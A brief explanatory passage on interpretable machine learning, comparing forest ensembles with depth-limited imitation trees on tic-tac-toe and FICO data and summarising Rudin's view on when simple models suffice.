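Ensembles can also remain more accurate than small trees when the outcome follows a complicated rule with little noise. In tic-tac-toe, the board determines whether a player has won, so a more detailed model can keep removing errors. On this task, Suknaic's forest was over seven percentage points more accurate than the best imitation tree of depth 6. On FICO, much of the remaining error may come from outcomes that the recorded features cannot predict, and extra leaves would not remove it.

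Rudin's claim that simple models usually match complex ones applies only to structured data with meaningful features, such as age or payment history. Individual pixels have no such meaning, so for images Rudin recommends neural networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples.
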